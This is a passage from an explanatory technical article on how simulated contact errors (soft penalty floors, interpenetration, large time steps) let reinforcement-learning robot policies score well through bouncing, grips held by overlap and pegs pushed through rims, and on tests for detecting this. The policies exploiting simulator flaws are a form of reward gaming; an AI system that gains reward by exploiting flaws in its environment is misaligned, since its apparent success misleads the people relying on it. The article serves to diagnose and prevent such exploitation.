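The policy set target positions for the joints, and a simple feedback controller moved the joints toward them with at most 20 N·m of torque. Each episode ended after 10 seconds, or earlier if the center of the trunk fell below 0.25 m. The researchers trained with five random seeds for each contact model and averaged the rewards.

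Learning progressed similarly on all the floors, but the penalty floor produced the highest reward and the largest average penetration depth. Schwarke and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the trampoline-like jumps that the spring-like ground allowed the policies to learn.

The reward did little to discourage bouncing. The height term falls off exponentially with the error in meters, so a trunk that is 5 cm too high loses only about 0.02 points per step. Standing still instead of moving at 1 m/s loses 0.63. No term penalizes vertical speed or hard landings. The joint-velocity term may have encouraged bouncing. A robot with twelve joints, each turning at 5 radians per second, loses 0.3 points. A robot that the floor pushes upward can move its joints more slowly and avoid some of that penalty.

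### How much energy the floor returned

The damping ratio depends on the mass that lands. ANYmal, a quadruped that researchers often use for walking experiments, gives a realistic scale. An earlier version weighed 33 kg, according to *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020). The robot in the 2024 simulation was a different one. For 33 kg landing on one foot, the damping ratio is

ζ = 3 / (2 × √(12,000 × 33)) = 0.0024

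Critical damping would require about 1,260 N·s/m, or 420 times as much. The next table gives the returned speed and energy for several masses, calculated with the formula for a damper that acts only on approach. The calculation leaves out gravity and time-step errors.

| Landing mass | Feet on the floor | Damping ratio | Speed returned | Energy returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 kg | 1 | 0.0024 | 99.6% | 99.3% |
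| 33 kg | 4 | 0.0048 | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| 10 kg | 1 | 0.0043 | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| 1 kg | 1 | 0.014 | 97.9% | 95.8% |

The exact mass of the robot therefore matters little. For any plausible value, the floor was close to a perfect spring.

A 33 kg robot that drops 5 cm and lands on all four feet hits the ground at about 1 m/s with 16.5 J of kinetic energy. The penalty floor's damping removes about 0.25 J, or 0.35 J if the calculation includes gravity, so the motors need to replace only about 2% of the energy for the next hop. On a hard floor with no restitution, a stiff-legged robot would lose all 16.5 J, and its motors would have to replace all of it.

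A real robot's legs would bend under such a landing, so these percentages are upper limits. The floor's peak force in this example is about 1,600 N, or 400 N per foot. A joint limited to 20 N·m can resist 400 N only if the line of the force passes within 5 cm of the joint. Unless the robot landed with its legs nearly straight, its motors would give way and absorb part of the energy. A lighter robot would need less torque.

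The simulated floor had the wrong material properties, but it probably created little energy. For an undamped spring advanced with semi-implicit Euler, the earlier bound limits the energy gain for the 33 kg robot on four feet to 0.9% per bounce at a 5 ms step and 0.04% at 1 ms. Damping removes more than either amount, so the robot could have bounced in much the same way even if the simulator had solved the floor's equations exactly. A light foot could still gain energy at a 5 ms step, where the bound for a landing mass of 1 kg is 8% and damping removes only 4%. At 1 ms, the bound for that mass falls to 0.3%.

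A soft floor is bouncy only if it also has little damping. The 33 kg robot would sink 7 mm while standing on four feet, and a soft rubber sole might compress by a similar amount, but ordinary rubber would turn more of each impact into heat than the simulated floor did. The result is evidence against using a soft floor with almost no damping. A more heavily damped floor might not have produced the same jumps.

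### Why a stiffer floor was not an easy fix

Schwarke and colleagues considered making the penalty floor stiffer to bring it closer to real ground. They found this infeasible because the gradients, which the learning algorithm uses to change the policy, quickly grew and diverged.

The landing errors calculated earlier show how a stiff floor can mislead this kind of algorithm. For an undamped ball at ωh = 1.2 with a 5 ms time step, a 1 mm change in entry depth can change the exit speed by about 0.2 m/s. In an exact solution, entry depth wouldn't affect exit speed. SHAC differentiates this error along with the rest of the simulated physics, which gives it a direction in which to exploit the error.

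More damping would reduce the bounce without making the spring stiffer, but the robot's lighter parts limit how much damping the simulation can use. Critical damping for a 33 kg body on one foot would be too strong for a 1 kg foot whose leg folds freely. With a 1 ms time step, the damper's first push would change the foot's speed by 1.26 times its landing speed and throw it back up. Half as much damping would avoid this reversal. The 33 kg body would then leave the ground at about 55% of its landing speed, which is still a noticeable bounce but returns only 30% of the energy instead of 99%. The damping also affects the gradients, so it is unclear whether SHAC could still learn to walk on such a floor.

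Schwarke and colleagues also compared SHAC with PPO, and the two reached nearly the same final reward. Both used hard contact, so the comparison doesn't show whether PPO would also have learned to bounce on the penalty floor.

### The same policy on hard ground

Schwarke and colleagues tested whether the jumping policy depended on the soft floor by running it with the hard contact model. The robot quickly lost its balance and fell.

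The calculations for the 33 kg robot suggest several reasons for the fall. On the penalty floor, a four-footed landing at 1 m/s lasts about a tenth of a second and sends the robot back up at nearly 1 m/s. A hard floor with no restitution stops the feet almost at once and gives the robot no upward speed. The policy would then act as if the robot were leaving the ground while it was still standing. The robot's feet would also meet resistance at the surface instead of sinking in.

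The fall shows that the policy depended on the penalty floor, but not which property of the floor it needed. Changing the model removed both the bounce and the sinking, and also changed how the simulator calculated friction. The trampoline-like motion and the high reward make the bounce a likely cause, but the test didn't vary the damping separately.

Policies trained on hard contact from the start learned to walk, but some placed their feet in odd positions, which Schwarke and colleagues blame on misleading gradients. In a hard model, the force switches on suddenly at the surface, so a small change in foot height usually has no effect on the calculated force. The gradient then does not reflect the support that lowering the foot slightly more would produce.

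The researchers also used a simple linear estimate of when impact occurred within a time step. This greatly reduced the penetration depth but hardly improved the walking, so more accurate contact didn't remove the learning problem, at least with this method.

### A softer contact without the bounce

Schwarke and colleagues then changed the hard model so that its force appeared gradually. Their solver calculates the impulse for a hard contact and multiplies it by

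1 / (1 + e^(−κ × depth))

Depth is negative above the floor, and κ sets how sharply the force switches on. The simulator applies half of the impulse when the foot is at the surface. With κ = 100 per meter, it applies 27% when the foot is still 10 mm above the floor and 73% when the foot is 10 mm deep. With κ = 1,000 per meter, it applies the same percentages at 1 mm above and 1 mm deep.

This smoothed contact is also unrealistic, because it starts to slow the foot before the foot touches anything, but it can't bounce the foot back. In the simplest case, with one contact and no restitution, the full impulse would be just enough to stop the foot. A fraction of that impulse slows the foot without reversing it, so the floor never returns energy. This is probably one reason the smoothed contact was harder to exploit than the penalty spring, though a policy could still learn to rely on the early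 support.

Policies trained with the smoothed model earned about the same reward as those trained with the hard one, and the robot walked more smoothly. They also kept working on hard contact, even when κ was only 100 during training. The researchers thought raising κ gradually from 100 to 1,000 during training was the most promising option, because the policy then finished training on a floor close to the hard one.

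The smoothed policy had an easier test than the penalty policy because the smoothed and hard models share a solver and a friction law, and differ only in how the impulse switches on. The penalty policy faced a different method of calculating both support and friction. Testing the smoothed policy in a second simulator or on a real robot would therefore give stronger evidence that it had learned to walk properly.

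### From simulation to a real robot

In *DiffSim2Real*, Bagajo, Schwarke and colleagues (2024) first trained policies with PPO in their smoothed simulator and ran them successfully in NVIDIA's hard-contact simulator, IsaacSim. They then trained a policy with SHAC and transferred it to a real ANYmal D, a later version of the 33 kg ANYmal. The robot walked, but they acknowledge that its movement was not yet better than with the best policies from ordinary reinforcement learning.

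The revised version of the 2024 paper appeared at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025 under a new title, *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation*. In it, Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2025) report successful transfer to a real quadruped with no further training on the robot. In a video accompanying Tech Briefs' *Differentiable Contact Unlocks Real-World Locomotion Control*, the researchers add that the robot follows arbitrary velocity commands and withstands external disturbances.

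In the 2025 version, the penalty policy's average return (the total reward in an episode) fell 85%, from 2,231 on the soft floor to 325 on the hard one. The penalty policy had the highest score in the 2024 experiments, but this time the smoothed policy scored slightly higher, with 2,255 on the hard floor. A floor that misleads a policy therefore doesn't always produce a suspiciously high reward.

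The two later descriptions of the soft-floor policies also leave out the trampoline-like jumps mentioned in the first. Bagajo and colleagues call the gaits stable, and the narration in the Tech Briefs video says the soft model enables successful learning, but both say the learned behavior doesn't transfer. A policy can apparently depend on a soft floor even when its gait looks acceptable, so watching for bouncing would miss some cases.

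The hardware tests used the smoothed policy. Bagajo and colleagues write in a caption that behavior learned on the soft floor doesn't transfer to real hardware, but their text bases this claim on the earlier comparison in simulation. The prediction is reasonable because a laboratory floor won't return 98% of a landing's energy, though a simulated comparison is weaker evidence than a fall by the real robot would be.

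The contact model was one of several things that prepared the policy for the real robot. Bagajo and colleagues randomly varied the simulated physics during training so that the policy couldn't rely on one exact set of conditions. They also limited the motors' torque according to speed, using measurements from real hardware, and changed the reward. They had to simplify how the simulator represented the robot's inertia before SHAC found a reasonable gait. The successful transfer shows that a policy trained with smoothed contact can work on a real floor, but it doesn't show how much the contact model contributed.

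## How does overlap help a policy grip, balance or insert a part?

A soft contact can help a policy without adding speed. It can cushion a landing, hold an object that would otherwise slip, or let a peg into a hole that should have stopped it. Researchers have documented false grips and false insertions in simulation, but the idea that a soft floor helps with landing and balance is mostly inferred from the contact equations.

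### Landing and standing

A landing robot loses its kinetic energy over some distance, and the average braking force, on top of the robot's weight, is the energy divided by that distance. A 30 kg robot that lands at 1 m/s has 15 J of kinetic energy. If its legs bend by 50 mm as it stops, the force averages 300 N. If its legs stay stiff, it has to stop within the distance that the contact between foot and floor allows. MuJoCo's default floor lets a body sink about 7 mm at this speed, so the force averages about 2,000 N. A hard foot on concrete might compress by only 1 mm, and the force would then average 15,000 N.

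A simulated robot doesn't break, so a hard landing doesn't lower a policy's reward unless the designer adds a penalty for it. A reward for small motor commands could even favor stiff-legged landings, because a nearly straight leg needs little motor torque.

Softness can also widen the support under a foot. A rigid foot that lands on its edge touches hard ground along a single line and tends to tip. If the foot is 100 mm wide and its edge sinks 7 mm, the far edge reaches the ground at any tilt up to 4°, and the robot can balance on the whole sole. The effect is much smaller once the robot stands still, because a resting depth of 0.37 mm compensates for a tilt of only 0.2°.

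The published evidence on landings doesn't involve learned policies. Abuelsamen describes a drop test with the humanoid robot Atlas in which the feet sank tens of millimetres into the floor in MuJoCo but stayed above it in Dojo, so overlap can provide a large cushion. By contrast, Abuelsamen cites a finding by Le Lidec and colleagues that the choice of contact model and solver hardly affected a simulated quadruped's speed on flat ground. Differences appeared only on rough, slippery terrain.

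### Fingers inside the object

Friction depends on how hard the finger presses, so deeper overlap alone doesn't improve a grip. To hold a 0.3 kg object between two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with about 3 N, whether it sinks in by 0.01 mm or 5 mm.

A soft contact keeps the grip force steadier. Suppose a motor holds a fingertip in place against an object with a force of 3 N. At a contact stiffness of 3,000 N/m, the fingertip overlaps the object by 1 mm, and a tremor of 0.1 mm changes the force by 10%. At 300,000 N/m, the overlap is only 0.01 mm, so the same tremor breaks the contact. Real rubber fingertips also steady the force, so the simulated advantage is false only if the simulated finger is softer than the real one. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that a calibrated soft contact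 can describe a rubber fingertip better than a rigid contact can.

Deep overlap can also trap an object. Engines commonly push overlapping shapes apart along the shortest way out. Once a finger has passed most of the way through a thin wall, the shortest way out is through the far side, so the contact force pushes the finger further through. The object then hangs on the finger and stays there even without friction.

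Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Midas*, saw something similar in Bullet when a gripper picked up a cup with a wall about 2 mm thick. One jaw went through the wall, and the cup stayed stuck to the gripper when the jaws opened. The researchers had scripted the motion, so no policy was involved.

*D-Grasp* (2021) used PPO to train a policy that controls a simulated human hand picking up household objects. For comparison, it also tested two scripted holds. One put the hand in a recorded human pose and kept it there with a joint controller. The other first moved the fingers to the nearest points on the object's surface, which on average roughly doubled the overlap. A hold succeeded if the object stayed in the hand for five seconds with no surface under it. The table gives the success rate and the volume of overlap in tests on new grasps.

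| Object | Scripted, recorded pose | Scripted, adjusted pose | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 50%, 5.8 cm³ | 100%, 13.4 cm³ | 50%, 1.6 cm³ |
| Mug | 50%, 3.0 cm³ | 100%, 9.1 cm³ | 83%, 1.3 cm³ |
| Large can | 17%, 4.2 cm³ | 17%, 10.7 cm³ | 83%, 1.7 cm³ |
| Average of 20 objects | 35%, 4.4 cm³ | 50%, 9.7 cm³ | 63%, 1.8 cm³ |

*D-Grasp* attributes high scores like the bowl's to objects that become entangled in the hand and can't fall. Fingers can end up on both sides of the thin walls of the bowl and the mug, which may be why extra overlap helped with them and not with the can. The adjusted pose may also have improved the grip without relying on overlap. Success rates such as 17% and 83% suggest that only a handful of grasps were tested per object, and the overlap volumes come from detailed shapes that the physics engine didn't use. The learned policy had the least overlap of the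 three, so these results don't show that it learned to exploit overlap.

Abuelsamen describes a simulated handover in which a learned hand takes an object from a scripted one. The learned hand's 94% success rate over 100 episodes includes cases in which the engine failed to resolve the collision and the object passed through the giver's hand. These cases make the result suspicious, but they don't show that the policy learned to cause them.

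Some researchers screen out such grasps. *DexGraspNet* (2022), a dataset of simulated grasps, keeps a grasp only if it holds the object under gravity from six directions and the hand sinks no more than 1 mm into the object. Training rarely includes a similar check. Abuelsamen examined 21 methods for turning an object in the hand, and none included a term for overlap in the reward. No paper in that survey reports how deep a fingertip sinks under the load of a grasp, so nobody can say how often learned grips depend on overlap.

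Deep overlap can also come with a worse grip. *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* (Frizza, 2026) describes a MuJoCo gripper whose detailed mesh fingers sank far into a cube and held it badly. Simple box-shaped fingers with the same friction and solver settings worked much better. Frizza had earlier made the contacts very stiff to reduce the overlap, but the gripper then sometimes squeezed the cube until it shot out at high speed.

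### A rim that lets the peg through

A peg that is off-center by more than the clearance should stop on the rim of the hole. In a simulator, the peg's edge may already overlap the rim when the contact registers. If the edge is 0.1 mm below the surface but overlaps the rim by only 0.05 mm sideways, the shortest way to separate them is sideways, so the contact pushes the peg toward the hole instead of holding it up. The sharp rim therefore acts like a chamfer, the bevelled edge that manufacturers add to guide parts in.

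In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) used MuJoCo to simulate dropping frictionless pegs from 1 mm above a 16 mm hole. Pegs up to 20 µm too large slipped in, even when the collision shapes were exact.

The peg's fall may explain this. After n steps from rest, semi-implicit Euler puts the peg g × h² × n(n+1)/2 below its starting point. With the 1 ms step in this test, the peg has fallen 1.03 mm after 14 steps, so it is 0.03 mm inside the plate when the contact registers. The damper removes nearly all its speed in the next step. If the peg overlaps the rim by less than 0.03 mm sideways, the shortest way out is sideways, so the pushes from opposite sides cancel and nothing holds the peg up. Bronars and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it predicts an effect of about the size they found.

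Soft walls also let a peg tilt too far. A tilted peg touches the hole on two opposite sides, and its largest possible tilt in radians is roughly the total clearance divided by the inserted length. With a clearance of 0.5 mm and 10 mm of peg in the hole, the limit is 2.9°. If the peg can sink 0.2 mm into the wall at each contact, the limit rises to 5.2°. Between those angles, the simulated peg can keep moving even though a rigid peg wouldn't fit.

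*Physical AI*, published in October 2026, describes MuJoCo's small overlaps as harmless for many tasks, but warns that in tight insertion or stacking, a simulated part can slide into place where the real one would bind. It also warns about success tests that check only depth, since a part can reach the right depth without being seated well enough to hold in a real fixture. Both warnings are general, and it gives no measured case for either.

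*CRISP* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for tight assembly and describes another source of error. MuJoCo and Drake simplify the contact equations to make them easier to solve, which leaves a small gap between sliding bodies. For Drake, Abuelsamen gives the gap as roughly the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a 2 ms step and a friction coefficient of 0.5, a peg sliding at 0.1 m/s would hover 0.1 mm above a plate. It might then pass over a small edge that would catch a real peg.

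Collision shapes can also make an insertion fail in simulation when it should succeed. Engines often build a hole from convex pieces, and pieces that only approximate its shape can leave wall material inside the opening. Bronars and colleagues tried three automatic methods of building a hole, and with each method's default plate, a perfectly centered peg stopped on the rim or jammed.

### IndustReal's overlap check

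In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to stop policies from learning to insert parts by overlapping them. They used PPO to train a simulated Franka robot arm to pick up pegs, carry them to a hole and insert them. The pegs were round or rectangular and 8 to 16 mm across, with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. Standard training was enough for picking up and carrying, but the insertion policies succeeded only about 12% of the time.

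Tang and colleagues then added three methods. One was a reward based on the distance between the peg's surface and its target position. Another was a curriculum, meaning a schedule that makes the task harder as the policy improves. The remaining method, which they call a simulation-aware policy update, reduces the influence of episodes with deep overlap. It works as follows:

1. The program picks 1,000 points on or inside the peg.
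2. It finds the distance from each point to the surface of the part with the hole.
3. It takes the depth of the deepest point inside that part as the overlap.
4. It uses this depth to decide how much the episode's return counts when the policy updates.

They trained four variants:

| Variant | Overlap above 1 mm | Overlap below 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| No check | full return | full return |
| Discard only | no effect on the policy | full return |
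| Weight only | return × weight | return × weight |
| Discard and weight | no effect on the policy | return × weight |

The weight is 1 − tanh(overlap/ε), where ε sets how quickly the weight falls as overlap grows. If ε were 1 mm, an episode with 0.1 mm of overlap would keep 90% of its return, and one with 0.5 mm would keep 54%.

Tang and colleagues tested each variant with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. They counted successes under several limits on overlap, from 0.5 mm to no limit. Success rates were below 40% at both extremes for the policies with no check, only discarding, or only weighting. Policies that combined discarding and weighting succeeded 84.9% to 87.6% of the time across all the limits. All four variants also used the new reward and the curriculum.

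Removing the 0.5 mm limit on overlap raised the combined method's success rate by at most 2.7 percentage points, so few of its successes involved deep overlap.

The low scores without the check are much weaker evidence that those policies succeeded by exploiting overlap. A policy that inserted pegs by pushing them through the rim should have scored well with no limit on overlap and badly with a strict one, but the policy without the check scored below 40% in both cases.

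Overlap may still have misled the policy. The distance reward increases as the peg gets closer to its target, even when the insertion fails. A policy could press the peg into the rim to increase that reward and never learn to line the peg up. Exploiting overlap this way would lower its success rate. Success rates alone can't distinguish this from ordinary difficulty in learning, but the rewards and overlap depths of failed episodes could.

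It is also unclear why the method needed both discarding and weighting. Discarding alone gives full credit to an episode with a 0.9 mm overlap, well beyond the clearance. Weighting alone could backfire if an episode's return is negative, which can happen when the reward subtracts the distance to the target. Multiplying a return of −10 by 0.1 gives −1, so a deep overlap would improve the score. Discarding the episodes with the deepest overlap would limit that mistake. The experiment didn't test these possible explanations.

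The check can also miss some overlaps. It compares only the peg with the part that has the hole, so it wouldn't detect a gripper finger sinking into the peg. If the program spread 1,000 points evenly over the surface of a peg 8 mm wide and 50 mm long, the points would be more than 1 mm apart, and a thin overlap at the rim could fall between them.

Over 600 trials on a real robot, the full system succeeded 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. The system also included a method for reducing positioning errors on the real arm, so these results don't show how much the overlap check contributed.

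### Later assembly policies

Abuelsamen reports that NVIDIA's later benchmark code for assembly still measures overlap and reduces the reward as the depth approaches a millimetre.

*InsertAnything* (2026) uses different methods. It trains a policy on a single simulated task, inserting a hexagonal part, and reports a 95.0% success rate over eight new tasks on a real robot. It attributes this result to a reward that coordinates alignment with insertion, smoother force signals, and a change to how the policy explores.

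Bronars and colleagues use no overlap penalty in their peg task. Their policy gets one bonus when the hole first captures the peg and another when the peg is fully seated, so pressing the peg into the plate earns no reward by itself. They also use exact collision shapes and vary the softness of the plate during training, with time constants from 2.5 to 10 ms. The formula for landing depth in MuJoCo gives a depth of 0.09 to 0.37 mm over this range for a peg that taps the plate at 0.1 m/s. A policy that relied on one softness would fail on many others.

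The robot had no camera or force sensor and found the hole from the motion of its own joints. It inserted real pegs in 173 of 237 trials (73%), with clearances of 0.5 to 1.5 mm per side. It inserted the tightest peg in 66% of trials. Insertion at these clearances therefore doesn't require an overlap penalty. The result doesn't show that the penalty was unnecessary in IndustReal, which used a different engine, a different reward and mostly tighter holes.

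### A simulator that forbids intersection

Midas makes overlap impossible instead of penalizing it. It uses Incremental Potential Contact, a method from computer graphics that finds each new set of positions by minimizing

inertia term + h² × (elastic energy + contact energy + joint energy)

The contact energy is zero until two surfaces are very close, and then rises without limit as the gap closes. The solver also checks the path of every trial movement and shortens any that would cross a surface, so bodies that start apart never overlap.

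Chen and colleagues trained policies in Midas and in Bullet on the same task. A gripper had to lower a cylinder with a radius of 35 mm into a container with an inner radius of 40 mm, leaving a 5 mm gap all round. They rewarded downward speed inside the container and gave a large bonus for reaching the target depth quickly. They also tried a wider cylinder that left a 1 mm gap.

| Result | Midas | Bullet |
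|---|---|---|
| Success with a 5 mm gap, after about 20 training rounds | over 90% | about 75% |
| Successful end positions that require overlap, after 30 rounds | none | 95% |
| Success with a 1 mm gap, after 20 rounds | 85% | 2% |

The end positions are the clearest published evidence of a learned policy succeeding through overlap. With a 5 mm gap, a cylinder whose center is more than 5 mm off the container's axis must overlap the wall, and 95% of the Bullet policy's successful insertions ended with the cylinder that far off. If the policy's success rate was still about 75% at that point, only about 4% of all attempts succeeded with the cylinder in a position that a real one could reach.

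Training rewarded moving down and didn't penalize hitting the wall, so it provided little incentive to center the cylinder if the engine let it through the wall anyway. Chen and colleagues didn't run the Bullet policy in Midas or on a real robot, so their results don't show what it would do at a solid wall.

The 2% success rate with the 1 mm gap probably reflects a blocked hole, so it is weak evidence about exploitation. Bullet added a fixed collision margin of 1 mm around shapes, which could fill the whole gap. In a separate test without learning, a 5 mm beam fit into a 10 mm notch in Bullet, but a 9 mm beam did not. The margin may also have affected the test with the larger gap.

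Midas requires more computation per step than a conventional robot simulator. It describes each body with 12 numbers, so a robot with seven moving links needs 84 before the joints remove some of them, while a conventional simulator uses seven joint angles. Each step also requires an iterative solution with repeated collision checks. Chen and colleagues compare the simulators by training rounds, not computing time, so training may have taken less time in Bullet.

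Forbidding overlap also doesn't make the materials realistic. *Physical AI* points out that the method doesn't guarantee realistic stiffness, damping or friction, which researchers still have to measure.

### Pushing with fitted soft contacts

A policy trained with soft contact can still work on a real robot. In *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues (2018) trained policies in MuJoCo to push a cylinder around a table with three small robot arms. They fitted the simulator to recordings of the real arms touching, pushing and sliding along an object, then ran the policies on the hardware without further training.

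The cylinder weighed 0.34 kg and had to follow a target that spiraled outward and then circled at a radius of 4 cm. Lowrey and colleagues also trained policies with the wrong mass, 0.4 kg, either fixed or randomly varied around that value. The table gives the average distance from the target over ten runs.

| Mass used in training | Error in simulation | Error on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 kg (correct) | 2.1 cm | 2.33 cm |
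| 0.4 kg | 2.65 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Varied around 0.4 kg | 2.15 cm | 2.52 cm |

Lowrey and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't identified the parameters for contact softness accurately, yet with the correct mass, the error was only 11% larger on the real robot than in simulation. Using the wrong mass increased the error much more, and varying the mass during training removed most of that increase. The researchers suspect that a policy trained on one model learns to exploit that model's particular properties.

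Pushing the cylinder is not very sensitive to unrealistically soft contact, because the fingers only have to press on its outside and the real fingertips had a soft silicone coating. An extra millimetre of overlap at a fingertip would be small compared with a tracking error of more than 2 cm, but it would exceed the whole clearance around one of IndustReal's pegs.

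## How can you tell whether a policy depends on a contact error?

Most tests keep the trained policy fixed and change only the simulator. The tests that take the least work add logging to a single run. Replaying a run with new settings takes a little more work, and moving a policy to another engine takes the most, especially if the comparison also needs newly trained policies.

### Depth and duration of contact

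The simplest check is to log the depth and duration of each simulated contact, then compare both with the real material. You can measure the real depth at rest by pressing the robot's weight onto its sole, and the duration of an impact by dropping the foot with an accelerometer attached.

A hard sole that stops a 1 m/s landing within 1 mm reaches its deepest point in about 1.6 ms if it behaves like a spring. On MuJoCo's default floor, the same landing sinks 7.4 mm and takes 20 ms to do so. The log has to record every physics step, because one entry per motor command could miss a short impact completely. According to MuJoCo's manual, most stored quantities after a step still describe the state before the bodies moved. A script that reads the contact distance and the velocity right after a step therefore combines values from two different times.

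Entry depths can also show whether a policy's landings are timed to the simulator's steps. If the timing is unrelated, entry depths should be spread evenly between zero and the distance the foot travels in one time step. On the undamped penalty floor with ωh = 1.2, about one in ten randomly timed landings gains at least 20% in speed. The probability that at least 30 of 100 independent landings would do so by chance is less than one in a million.

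Landings in a steady gait aren't independent. A stride that happens to last a whole number of time steps will repeat the same entry depth at each landing, even if the policy isn't steering towards it. Small random pushes help to separate this coincidence from steering, since a policy that steers its landings should, after a push, return to the depths that benefit it.

Penetration depth alone doesn't measure the error. Deep contact can be correct, because a real rubber foot may compress by several millimetres, and a stiff spring can create a lot of energy at a shallow depth. With a stiffness of 4 million N/m, an entry depth of 1 mm puts 2 J into the spring, which equals the kinetic energy of the 1 kg ball at 2 m/s.

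### The energy account

An energy account shows whether the floor supplied energy that it never received:

work by the contact = change in mechanical energy − work by motors − work by other outside forces

As in the earlier test for a passive floor, the result should never be positive over a full contact. Engineers apply the same rule to real robots. *Desired Impedance Allocation for Robotic Systems* (2025) adds up the power during contact and requires the robot to absorb energy rather than inject it.

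In an example without gravity, a 1 kg foot lands at 2 m/s on an undamped floor with a stiffness of 57,600 N/m. A motor pulls the foot upward with a steady 40 N. The simulator uses a 5 ms time step and first registers contact when the foot is 10 mm below the floor's surface.

| Moment | Height | Upward velocity | Kinetic energy | Energy in the spring | Motor's work so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
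| Contact registers | −10 mm | −2.00 m/s | 2.00 J | 2.88 J | 0 |
| After one push | −4.6 mm | 1.08 m/s | 0.58 J | 0.61 J | −0.09 J |
| After two pushes | 8.4 mm | 2.60 m/s | 3.39 J | 0 | 0.28 J |

The foot gains 1.39 J, of which the motor supplies 0.28 J and the floor the other 1.1 J. Attributing the whole gain to the floor would overstate the error by a quarter.

An energy account that starts or stops in the middle of a contact has to include the energy stored in the spring, because even an exact spring gives energy to the foot as it expands. If the 1 kg ball lands at 2 m/s on an undamped floor and the account starts at the deepest point, the ball appears to gain 2 J, although it had put that energy into the spring on the way down.

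An energy account that includes the spring also has to start at the last step before the contact registers, when the spring is still empty. In the table, the spring already holds 2.88 J when the contact registers, although no work was done to supply that energy. If the account starts there, the total falls from 4.88 J to 3.39 J, which looks like a loss and hides the created energy.

MuJoCo doesn't store the surface's deformation, so there is no simple spring energy to add during a contact. The energy account should therefore cover only complete contacts, from first touch to separation. MuJoCo can report a model's potential and kinetic energy, but its manual doesn't say that the total includes contacts.

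A few other details can spoil the result:

- For every force, including gravity, the work should use the average of the velocities before and after the step. With semi-implicit Euler, using the change in height instead makes a perfect bounce of a 1 kg ball at 2 m/s appear to gain about 0.1 J at a 5 ms step.
- Friction needs its own entry. On a floor that stays still, friction can only remove energy.
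- When two moving bodies touch, such as a finger and a cup, the sum has to include the work on both.
- To catch position corrections in PhysX and Bullet, the account also needs the change in height that the velocities don't explain.

A walking robot often has at least one foot on the ground, so an energy account for the whole robot may never include a moment without contact. Adding up force times velocity separately for each foot avoids this problem.

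The robot's flight phases provide a baseline, because the floor does no work then and any energy imbalance must have another source. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov measured such errors in a floating humanoid with gravity, contacts, joint limits and motors switched off. The humanoid's energy should have stayed constant, but it drifted by an amount that depended on the engine and time step. An energy surplus during contact is weak evidence of a contact error unless it clearly exceeds the imbalance in flight.

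Testing the engine without a policy also helps. A benchmark by Legged Robotics includes bouncing balls and an energy test with a simulated ANYmal. In its test of a single elastic bounce, RaiSim had the highest rating of five engines and MuJoCo had the lowest. Such a test can reveal an error but can't show whether a policy uses it.

The account can't detect a floor made of the wrong material, such as the nearly undamped one that let a quadruped bounce.

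### A half-cheetah with no energy account

The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane and has been used for years to compare learning algorithms. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Rajan and colleagues trained it in MuJoCo with PETS, an algorithm that learns to predict the robot's motion and plans its actions from those predictions. They used a program to tune the algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate and how far ahead it plans.

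Some of the tuned agents stopped running and turned continuous cartwheels. The five best reached a return of around 50,000 per episode, and the best tuned settings gave roughly ten times the final return of the hand-tuned ones. In one variant, the tuning program replaced poor performers with earlier, better ones, and most of the agents kept running and scored around 10,000. Zhang and colleagues think this variant removed stumbling agents before they could turn their falls into rolls.

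An episode lasted 1,000 steps and the reward was forward speed, so a return of 50,000 means an average of about 50 m/s, or 180 km/h. Some runs got so fast that the simulation failed with a numerical overflow. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the work, reproduces a warning from MuJoCo's log of an invalid or huge acceleration about 40 seconds into a run.

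Zhang and colleagues say a bug lets the half-cheetah's forward speed grow without limit. They place the bug in MuJoCo in one caption and in the half-cheetah environment in another, but they don't identify the faulty calculation or analyze the contact forces.

Soft contact is one possible cause. With a 10 ms physics step, a body moving at 50 m/s travels half a metre between checks, so a limb could be deep in the floor before the simulator detected the contact. But fast rotation can also cause integration errors without any contact, and the joint limits are soft constraints that could also add energy. The motors might have supplied most of the energy without any simulation error, because a rolling body can keep gaining speed if nothing slows it down. Measuring where the cartwheels' energy came from before the overflow could have distinguished between these explanations.

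### Replaying with a shorter time step

If the simulator creates energy because its time steps are too long, shorter steps should reduce how much the policy benefits. You can test this by running the same policy with half the time step and the same stiffness and damping. The policy should still act at the same rate in simulated time, so if it sent a command every four steps of 5 ms, it should now send one every eight steps of 2.5 ms.

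For an undamped penalty spring with ωh = 1.2, the best landing gains 55% in energy. Halving the time step lowers the upper bound on the gain to 10%, and halving it again lowers the bound to 2.3%. Testing two or three step sizes gives better evidence than testing one, because the actual gain doesn't always shrink with every small reduction in the step.

Designers of force-feedback devices know a similar rule. They program a motorized handle to push back like a wall, and the computer updates the force at fixed intervals. *Discrete-time control of bilateral teleoperation systems* (2020) gives the condition for a wall that creates no energy:

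b > KT/2 + B

Here b is the handle's own damping, K and B are the wall's stiffness and damping, and T is the update interval. With K = 57,600 N/m and B = 0, the handle needs at least 144 N·s/m of damping at T = 5 ms and 72 N·s/m at 2.5 ms. According to *Force/Torque-Based Kinematic Adaptation for Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2026), a robot arm programmed to move as if it had too small a mass can also inject energy at every update when it touches something stiff.

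Even an accurate replay soon diverges from the original because, according to MuJoCo's manual, contact quickly magnifies tiny numerical differences. Recorded motor commands become useless soon after the time step changes, because the robot is no longer where it was when the policy chose them. One remedy is to let the policy choose new commands as the robot moves, and to average the results over many episodes.

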